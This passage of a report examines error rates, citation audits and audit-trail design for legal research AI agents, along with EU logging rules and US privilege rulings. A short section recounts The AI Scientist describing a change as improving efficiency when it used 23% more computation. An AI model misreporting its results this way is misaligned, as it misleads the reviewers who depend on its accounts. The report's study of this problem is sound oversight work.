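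In its developers' own tests, which simulated legal consultations, document drafting and trials, LawThinker scored 11% higher than ReAct and similar frameworks. The gains were largest for format and procedure. When drafting complaints, LawThinker scored 87.7 out of 100 for following the required structure, compared with 50.1 for ReAct. For the laws cited in simulated criminal trials, LawThinker scored 40.4 and ReAct 34.5. Search-o1, an agent that searches when it is unsure but has no separate verifier, scored 39.5, so verification may have done little to improve the citations.

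Zhou and colleagues tested a somewhat different version of LawThinker. The agent first answers with the search tools, then examines its answer with the checking tools in a second pass, which they describe as optional. They also removed the tools that let LawThinker store verified information for later.

### Results for the three frameworks

Each cell shows the share of runs with at least one error of law, then the share with at least one error of process.

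| Model | LawThinker | Plan-and-Execute | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0% / 46.2% | 90.5% / 66.6% | 90.3% / 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% / 62.7% | 88.2% / 64.3% | 87.9% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.6% / 75.4% | 89.2% / 82.9% | 87.5% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.1% / 86.0% | 90.6% / 84.4% | 87.7% / 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% / 93.1% | 92.1% / 85.5% | 94.4% / 82.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct had the lowest overall error rate, 89.0%. When both agents used GPT-5.4, LawThinker had process errors in far fewer runs than ReAct, but errors of law in almost as many.

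The other four models, however, had process errors in more runs under LawThinker than under ReAct, by about 1 percentage point for Gemini and 12 for Qwen3.5-27B. A separate verification stage gives a model more instructions to follow and more tools to handle, which may have hurt the weaker models more than the verification helped them.

Counting runs with "at least one" error can also hide progress, because a run with one error counts the same as a run with ten. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the share of applicable kinds of error that appear in an average run. For errors of law, this share fell from ReAct to LawThinker for the two strongest models, from 30.2% to 27.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.9% to 25.8% for Gemini. It rose slightly for the three Qwen models.

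### Errors in using the tools

The benchmark distinguishes calling a tool wrongly from misreading its results. Calling errors include choosing the wrong tool, supplying a wrong article number, skipping a necessary call and repeating a failed one. An agent misreads a result if, for example, it mistakes the year 2018 for 2008, considers only the first of five articles, or relies on a summary instead of the full text. Irrelevant search results do not count against an agent unless it uses them.

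Some of these errors matter more than others. An agent that uses law_retrieval when it already knows the article number makes a calling error, even if the search returns the right article. Under LawThinker, calling a checking tool too early is also an error. Both break the framework's rules but don't necessarily harm the answer, whereas a misread date could change the outcome of a case.

An agent that never calls a tool cannot make either kind of error, so an agent's low rate of process errors may partly mean that it used its tools less. That is not a good sign if it relied on memory instead.

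### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Zhou and colleagues examined the runs in which the agent correctly answered a question with a fixed answer. On average, 68% of these runs still contained at least one error of law, and 37% contained an error of process. Errors of law were common with every combination of model and framework, from 61% of runs for GPT-5.4 with ReAct to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker. The rate of process errors varied more, from 7% to 85%.

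LawThinker's advantage with GPT-5.4 disappears in these runs. Process errors occurred in 11% of its correct runs, compared with 8% under ReAct. Its lower overall rate of process errors must therefore come from open-ended questions or questions it answered wrongly.

The correct answer may not have depended on the error. An agent may misstate the law about an option that it rejects for another reason, or reach the right option by eliminating the others. But a lawyer who copies the reasoning into a brief would also copy the error.

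A simpler test, graded by a program rather than a language model, supports this finding. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) tested four models without tools on 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exam. Liao asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not ask for citations. The program compared any articles the models cited with the one that governed each question. Depending on the model and the area of law, 18% to 41% of all responses gave the right answer but cited only other articles. The program accepted only the governing article, though some of the others may also have been relevant.

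Liao then added a sentence telling the models they could leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. On the civil law questions, three of the models cited an article in 71% to 90% of their responses before the change and in about 5% after it. Their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so they evidently did not need the article numbers to choose an answer. A rule that an agent may cite only what it has fetched would remove such numbers or make the agent look them up, but it would not make the agent's reasoning depend on the text.

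### Why the effect of exact lookup remains unknown

The results show that agents with an exact lookup tool can still make many errors of law. They do not show how many errors the tool prevented, because all 15 configurations of the three frameworks had law_check and Zhou and colleagues never ran the same agent without it.

Comparing the frameworks does not answer the question either, because they differ in many other ways. The three frameworks' rates were within about 2 percentage points of each other in each group of legal errors, including the sources group. But the sources group combines invented articles, which a lookup should catch, with real articles that do not apply, so errors of the second kind could hide a drop in the first.

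The remaining three configurations use LRAS, a family of small models trained for legal research that can search but have no exact lookup. They are the closest the benchmark comes to comparing agents with and without exact lookup. They made errors of law in 90.9% to 92.2% of runs, within the range of the agents that had law_check. LRAS also differs from those agents in its underlying models and training, so the similarity is weak evidence about the effect of exact lookup.

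Yang and colleagues removed parts of LawThinker to see what each contributed. Performance fell in all six types of task when they took out the verifier. But this removed all six checking tools and the extra reasoning at once, so the loss could have come from any of them. The US test of citation checking has a similar limit, because Liu and colleagues compared agents with tools to models without them.

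*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of an existence check. An agent wrote research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law, using search tools for legislation and cases. A language model then revised the reports using either a list showing which citations existed or a fuller assessment that also covered whether the report described each source accurately and whether the source supported the claim. The scores are out of 100.

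| Report | Source exists | Description is accurate | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 91.1 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| Revised with the existence check | 99.8 | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Revised with the full assessment | 98.4 | 97.1 | 92.9 |

The existence check nearly eliminated invented sources but did not reduce the other two problems. The fuller assessment reduced all three, though partly because the revising model received feedback on the same criteria used to score it. Both revisions left the reports with less supporting authority because the model removed some bad citations without replacing them.

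This still does not measure exact lookup as an agent would use it. The revising model learned from the existence check only whether a source was real, whereas law_check returns the text, which an agent could also use to correct a bad description. To measure this, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same questions with and without law_check, and count invented, misdescribed and inapplicable articles separately. They would also need a version in which search returns only snippets, because full-text search results make the lookup partly redundant. No published test of this kind has turned up.

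### Why these are not everyday error rates

Zhou and colleagues chose difficult questions. They gave each question with a fixed answer to six language models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. None of the six was a leading model of 2026, so stronger agents could still answer some of these questions. But the procedure removed the routine questions that make up much of everyday legal research.

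It could also have favored questions with a wrong official answer, since a model that gave the legally correct answer would be marked wrong every time. Two legal experts checked the answers and corrected or removed faulty ones. This took an estimated 170 to 250 hours, or roughly three to four and a half minutes per question, which leaves little time for difficult points of law.

The open-ended questions did not go through this filter, but they call for longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Nearly every run that involved analyzing a case or writing a court's reasoning contained an error of law, as did 82% of runs on questions of legal knowledge.

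A language model also graded the runs. For each question, it received the official answer, a checklist and the full record of the agent's work, and decided whether each kind of error was present. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafted the checklists, and legal experts reviewed them. In a sample of 1,395 decisions, the grader agreed with the experts 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 95.1% of the time.

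Even occasional false alarms can greatly inflate a count of runs with at least one error. Suppose 15 kinds of error could apply to a question and the grader wrongly reports each 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the grader will report at least one error in about 54% of flawless runs (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The 5% is illustrative, because the published agreement rate does not separate false alarms from missed errors.

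One misunderstanding can also count as several errors. Agents that got a deadline wrong were 2.8 times as likely as average to get the route of appeal wrong. Counting related errors separately raises the number of error types per run, but not the share of runs with at least one error.

Comparisons between frameworks are more reliable than the rates themselves, because every agent had the same questions and the same grader. They are not perfectly fair, since a framework that produces a longer record gives the grader more text to find fault with.

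## Research logs: what a reviewer can reconstruct

The LexAgentHallu grader received the full record of each run, so it could find errors even when the final answer was correct. A lawyer who receives an AI research report can look for the same errors only if the product keeps an audit trail, a record of searches, choices, retrieved texts and claims that shows how the agent reached its answer.

### The research log in CoCounsel

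CoCounsel's Deep Research feature plans a research project, searches Westlaw and Thomson Reuters' practice guides, and writes a report with citations. Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like* promises "a detailed audit trail". Each report includes a research log showing the questions the agent explored, the sources it consulted and how it reached its conclusions.

According to Thomson Reuters' user instructions, *Run a Deep Research query*, the user chooses a report that takes 3, 7 or 10 minutes and can watch the agent's steps as it works. The finished report lists these steps at the bottom of its table of contents. Clicking a citation opens a box with a link to the full document, an AI-written summary of it and the supporting snippet.

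A reviewer can use the snippet and the link to check whether a source supports a sentence. The summary is less useful because a model wrote it and may have made the same mistake as the agent.

Thomson Reuters's public descriptions leave other questions unanswered:

| What a reviewer may want to know | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| Which questions did the agent explore? | The research log lists them |
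| Which passage supports this citation? | The citation box shows a snippet |
| Which search results did the agent reject, and how high did they rank? | Nothing |
| When did the agent retrieve the text, and which version was it? | Nothing |
| What did the draft say before the automatic check? | Nothing |

CoCounsel may store more than it shows to customers. But without a record of the exact version the agent read, a reviewer who follows a link months later can't be sure the text is the same. Thomson Reuters reports that its editors correct more than 100,000 errors a year in the text of court opinions, so even an old decision can change slightly.

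Thomson Reuters' *Agentic AI in practice* describes the step in the last row of the table. A second agent compares each sentence of the company's in-depth reports with its citation and rewrites passages where necessary. This probably removes some errors, but a reviewer would need the earlier draft to see whether the second agent corrected a claim or introduced a mistake.

A separate feature, Verify, shows the supporting language for each legal claim. It can also find relevant authority missing from the report, according to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*. This helps reviewers catch omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice. However, the reviewer cannot tell from Verify whether the first agent failed to find a missing case or found it and rejected it.

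Thomson Reuters markets the visible research process as "a defensible audit trail", but its help page, *Use Deep Research*, tells lawyers never to advise a client or write a brief from a report without further research. This is consistent with lawyers' duty to verify what they file.

### One complete record

The example below shows what a fuller record could contain. The question, the law and all the details are invented.

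| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "I rent a pitch for my mobile home. On March 10, 2026 the site owner told me the rent would rise on April 15. Was that enough notice?" | Whether the agent answered the right question |
| Search query | "notice period rent increase", law in force on March 10, 2026 | Whether the query left out an important fact |
| Ranked candidates | 1. Rental Act § 12, rent increases; 2. Rental Act § 31, mobile home pitches; 3. Rental Act § 40, deposits | Which alternatives the agent had |
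| Chosen identifier | Rental Act § 12 | Which source it used |
| Fetch time | June 2, 2026, 14:05 UTC | Which state of the database it read |
| Version | In force since January 1, 2024 | Whether this was the law on the relevant date |
| Extent | Complete section | Whether the tool cut the text short |
| Hash | 7c1e…90ab | Whether the text has changed since |
| Quoted passage | "A landlord must give the tenant 30 days' written notice of an increase." | Whether the words are in the source |
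| Claim | "The notice was valid because the owner gave more than 30 days." | Whether the passage supports it |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, shortened here. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A program should therefore hash only the text of the provision, because if it hashes the whole web page, a new menu on the website will change the hash and look like a change in the law.

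The execution log in de Martim's SAT-Graph design contains several of these fields, including the ranked candidates and the version dates. The last two fields link the retrieved text to the answer, so the application that writes the answer has to record them.

A reviewer can see from the log when the agent chose the wrong source. Suppose § 31 requires 60 days' notice for mobile home pitches, and a site owner gave only 36. The search query did not mention mobile homes, but § 31 still appeared second in the results, and the agent chose another source. If § 31 had been missing from the results, the developer would need to improve the search or the collection rather than how the agent chooses sources.

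Even if § 12 were the right section, the claim would be unsupported, because the passage requires written notice and the user wrote only that the owner "told" them. Software that compares quotations would accept this record because the quotation is accurate. A person who reads the question, passage and claim together can find the problem in less than a minute.

Suppose a reviewer fetches § 12 again in December, for the same date in March, and gets a different hash. The reviewer can tell from the hash that the text has changed, but needs a snapshot, a saved copy of the text the agent received, to see how. If the snapshot has 30 days and the database now has 45 for the same date, the publisher has probably corrected an error in the database, and the agent quoted its source accurately. Without the snapshot, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the agent invented the figure.

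A hash is weak evidence if the person who keeps the log can change both the text and the hash. A digital signature, or a copy of the hash held by someone else, makes later tampering easier to detect.

### Claim-level auditability

A complete log can still take too long to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for agents that write scientific reports. An independent reviewer must be able to verify the claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the cited sources and a structured record that connects them. An agent fails this standard if the reviewer has to rerun its work or piece together its reasoning from raw logs.

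The standard does not specify how much less effort is enough. The comparison also needs a sensible baseline. An agent may write a report in three minutes, and no lawyer could check it in a fraction of that time. Rasheed and colleagues mostly compare checking time with the hours an expert would need to do the research, which is also the comparison that matters to a law firm.

The structured record is a graph with three kinds of entries. A source entry has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning entry records an inference, its type and the model that made it. A claim entry records a statement and its place in the report. Links between the entries show, for example, that one supports or contradicts another. For legal research, the source entry would also need a version date.

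Two of their measures apply directly to legal citations:

- **Provenance coverage** is the number of claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by the number of all claims.
- **Provenance soundness** is the number of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough, divided by the number of all citations. Each pair of a claim and a source counts as one citation, and gets a support score from 0 to 1 that must exceed a chosen threshold.

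Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, and a reviewer can trace 8 of them to a source. The answer's coverage is 8/10, or 0.8. If those 8 claims have 12 citations and 9 of the citations pass the threshold, its soundness is 9/12, or 0.75.

Neither soundness nor coverage is enough alone. An agent can raise its soundness by deleting its weakest citations and keeping the claims, which lowers coverage, or raise its coverage by attaching a loosely related case to every claim, which lowers soundness. Software can calculate coverage fairly easily once the links exist. Calculating soundness requires judging whether each source supports its claim, and if a language model does this, its errors affect the score.

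Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring how many conflicts between sources a report discloses, and how many minutes an expert needs to check a claim. They do not report such times for any agent, so it is unclear how much work their graph would save.

The method also works better for checking what an agent wrote than for finding what it left out. A reviewer can quickly confirm that § 12 contains the quoted words, but confirming that no other section applies could take as long as the original research. A list of rejected candidates gives the reviewer a place to start.

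### The L-MARS citation audit

Yuan and Wang (2026) carried out a claim-by-claim audit of this kind in *L-MARS*. L-MARS is an open legal research system in which one agent searches the web and another judges whether the results are good enough to answer the question. If they are not, the second agent writes a better query and the search continues.

The audit used 100 multiple-choice questions from US bar exams. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered them under four conditions: from memory, after a single search, with L-MARS's repeated searches, and with an added step that tried to replace broken links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into factual claims and compared each claim with its cited source, without using the other search results.

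| | Memory only | One search | Repeated search | Search with link repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 71% | 76% | 69% |
| Claims checked | 646 | 589 | 621 | 576 |
| Source supports the claim | 0% | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Source partly supports it | 0% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Source does not support it | 0% | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Source unreachable | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
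| No citation | 98.9% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |

Retrieval hardly affected the share of correct answers, but repeated search more than doubled the share of supported claims compared with a single search. Even then, over half of the claims cited a source that did not support them.

Yuan and Wang summarize the results with an F1 score, which combines the share of citations that fully support their claims with the share of all claims that have such support. The score rose from 0.13 with one search to 0.25 with repeated search, a statistically significant difference. Link repair raised it to 0.29, but that gain could be due to chance.

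Link repair also shows why coverage and soundness should be considered together. When the system could not replace a broken link, it deleted the citation and kept the claim. The share of remaining citations that fully supported their claims rose from 27% to 37%, which roughly corresponds to higher soundness. But the number of supported claims fell from 147 to 135, and the share of claims with no citation nearly tripled.

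These support rates are probably low partly because bar exam questions mainly require applying familiar rules, and the model was instructed to use legal knowledge from its training along with the retrieved sources. Many citations may therefore have been attached to claims the model could already make without the sources. Yuan and Wang had also switched off the system's CourtListener search, so it relied on the open web.

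A smaller test used 50 questions about recent legal changes, such as the standard tax deduction for 2025. The three systems that searched before writing had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.77. GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search scored 0.22, although it answered 90% of the questions correctly. Citations seem more reliable when the answer depends on the retrieved text, but the design of the system still matters.

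### Links that changed or died

A language model labeled the claims in the audit, so Yuan and Wang had a person check 65 of them without seeing the model's labels. Claude Opus 4.7 opened the links and picked out relevant passages for that person to read.

The agreement was too low to validate the labels. On the simple question of whether a source fully supported a claim, Cohen's kappa was 0.46, below the minimum of 0.55 that the researchers had set in advance. Much of the disagreement was about whether a source could be reached at all:

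| First result | Second result |
|---|---|
| Gemini reached 20 links during the audit | The later human check could not reach 15 of them |
| The human check reached 15 links | Gemini had labeled 10 of them unreachable |

The 65 claims came in equal numbers from each type of verdict, so these figures don't measure how often links fail in general. They also don't mean that 15 pages disappeared, because some websites may have blocked one program and not the other, and the two checks defined "unreachable" somewhat differently. Pages going offline would explain only the first row, since the links in the second row worked later.

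A reviewer who has only a web address may be unable to repeat the check. With a snapshot, the reviewer can compare the claim with the saved text even if the page has moved, changed or blocked the reviewer's software. Yuan and Wang describe their system's steps as reproducible from the same query and settings, but this can be true only if the web search also returns the same pages.

### A connector that logs calls and one that keeps versions

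Two small MCP connectors each provide part of an audit trail, according to their developers. No independent tests of either were found.

MateMatic's *gb-eli-mcp* gives agents access to UK legislation, judgments and government documents. Every response links to the official source. Each time an agent uses a tool, the connector adds one line to a log file on the user's computer, but MateMatic does not document what that line contains. If it contains only a time and a tool name, a reviewer could tell that the agent fetched some law, but not which one.

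Lex covers Luxembourg legislation and selected EU acts, and its main purpose is to preserve past versions. In August 2026 it held 4,705 dated versions of 1,409 Luxembourg works, according to data.public.lu's *Lex* (2026). According to the developer's description, reproduced in Glama's *Lex*, the system never overwrites a text. If an official publisher corrects an old version, Lex adds the correction and keeps the earlier text.

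In one example, a user asked what Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation required on March 1, 2020. The article sets minimum capital for banks. Lex returned the version valid from December 25, 2019 to June 26, 2020, with capital ratios of 4.5%, 6% and 8%. It also listed seven distinct texts of the article since 2013, each with its own dates, link and hash.

The provenance tool returns the source address, the retrieval time, the hashes and a digital signature. A reviewer can use each article's hash to trace it to the file that the official publisher released and check that Lex extracted the article correctly. If Lex has no text for a date, it returns a specific refusal, such as "no_version_for_date", instead of the nearest version.

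| | gb-eli-mcp | Lex |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's calls | One line per call, stored locally | None mentioned |
| Preserved past versions | None mentioned | Yes, with dates |
| Hashes of the texts | None mentioned | Yes |
| Question it can help answer | What did the agent do? | What did the law say? |

Of the two, Lex solves the harder problem for a reviewer. An application that runs an agent can easily log the tool calls itself, but it cannot recover an old text that nobody saved. However, Lex depends on one developer, who pays for the hosting. A law firm that needs a record to last for years should save the text and its hash in its own files instead of relying on the link.

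Neither CourtListener's server nor the two connectors receive the agent's answer, so the application has to record which claim each passage supports. It should also save the full list of search results.

### Why a recorded reason may not be the real one

In the rental example, the log might also contain the sentence "I chose § 12 because it is the most specific rule." A reviewer can use the log to prove that the agent fetched § 12 and wrote this sentence, but not that this was why it chose § 12. The model produces its explanations the same way as the rest of its text, and the agent may have chosen § 12 because it was the first result.

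Rasheed and colleagues discuss a similar case from science. The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, had to reduce the computation used in training neural networks without lowering their accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the system still described the result as improved efficiency in its paper. The logs contained the programs and measurements, but evaluators could not determine from them why the system had drawn that conclusion.

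Running the agent again would not answer the question, because the model's output may differ the second time. The proposed graph has the same limit. Its reasoning entries are easier to read than a raw log, but if a model generates them, they are still only a generated description of what it did.

The tests by Liao and Verma give another reason for caution. Models cited article numbers that they did not need in order to choose an answer, and GPT-5 often justified a wrong choice of page with words that were not on that page.

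A reviewer can treat a stated reason as another claim to check. The text of § 31 shows that § 12 was not the most specific rule, whatever led the agent to choose it. A developer who wants to keep the error from recurring needs to know more about its cause. They could run the question many times with the search results in a different order each time. If the agent usually picks whatever comes first, its explanation was probably false. Such testing is too much work for every answer, but reasonable for a product that many lawyers use.

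### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act will require some legal research systems to keep logs, but the duty does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, and those used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

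These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

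The duty depends on what the provider intends the system for. It can apply to a tool intended for judges' legal research, but a tool sold to law firms for preparing their own cases is outside the court category. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, so some courthouse programs will not count as high-risk.

The Act requires logs that make the system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose, but it does not list the fields that a court's research log must contain. *Article 12* has a more detailed list, which includes the database the system searched and the input that produced a match, but that list applies only to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the duty, advises developers to base what they log on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

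A court system might therefore meet the duty without storing rejected search results or hashes. Later standards could be more specific. The first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, and most of the others were still in development.

Providers and users will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer, so a court that wants to be able to explain its research to a higher court should keep its logs until the case is over.

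### Whether opponents can demand the log

A detailed log can reveal a client's problem and the arguments a lawyer rejected. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results on records of AI use.

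In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant in New York used Claude on his own initiative to analyze his defense and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, its provider's terms did not promise confidentiality, and the lawyers had not told the defendant to use it. Rakoff left open whether he might have ruled differently if they had.

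In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a self-represented woman to hand over records of her AI use. The judge treated the records as work product and the AI program as a tool, not a person to whom the woman had disclosed her thinking.

Neither case involved a law firm's log from a research product. A lawyer who uses such a product to prepare for litigation has a stronger claim to work-product protection than the defendant in *Heppner* had, but that does not make every log confidential. In *Farris*, the court ordered the lawyer to explain how he had used AI and checked his citations.

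A firm can prepare for such an order by storing the log in two parts. One would contain the identifiers, version dates, hashes and texts of the sources cited in the filing. The other would contain the client's question, the search queries, the rejected candidates and the draft claims. The firm could then show a court which texts the agent retrieved without automatically revealing the rest.
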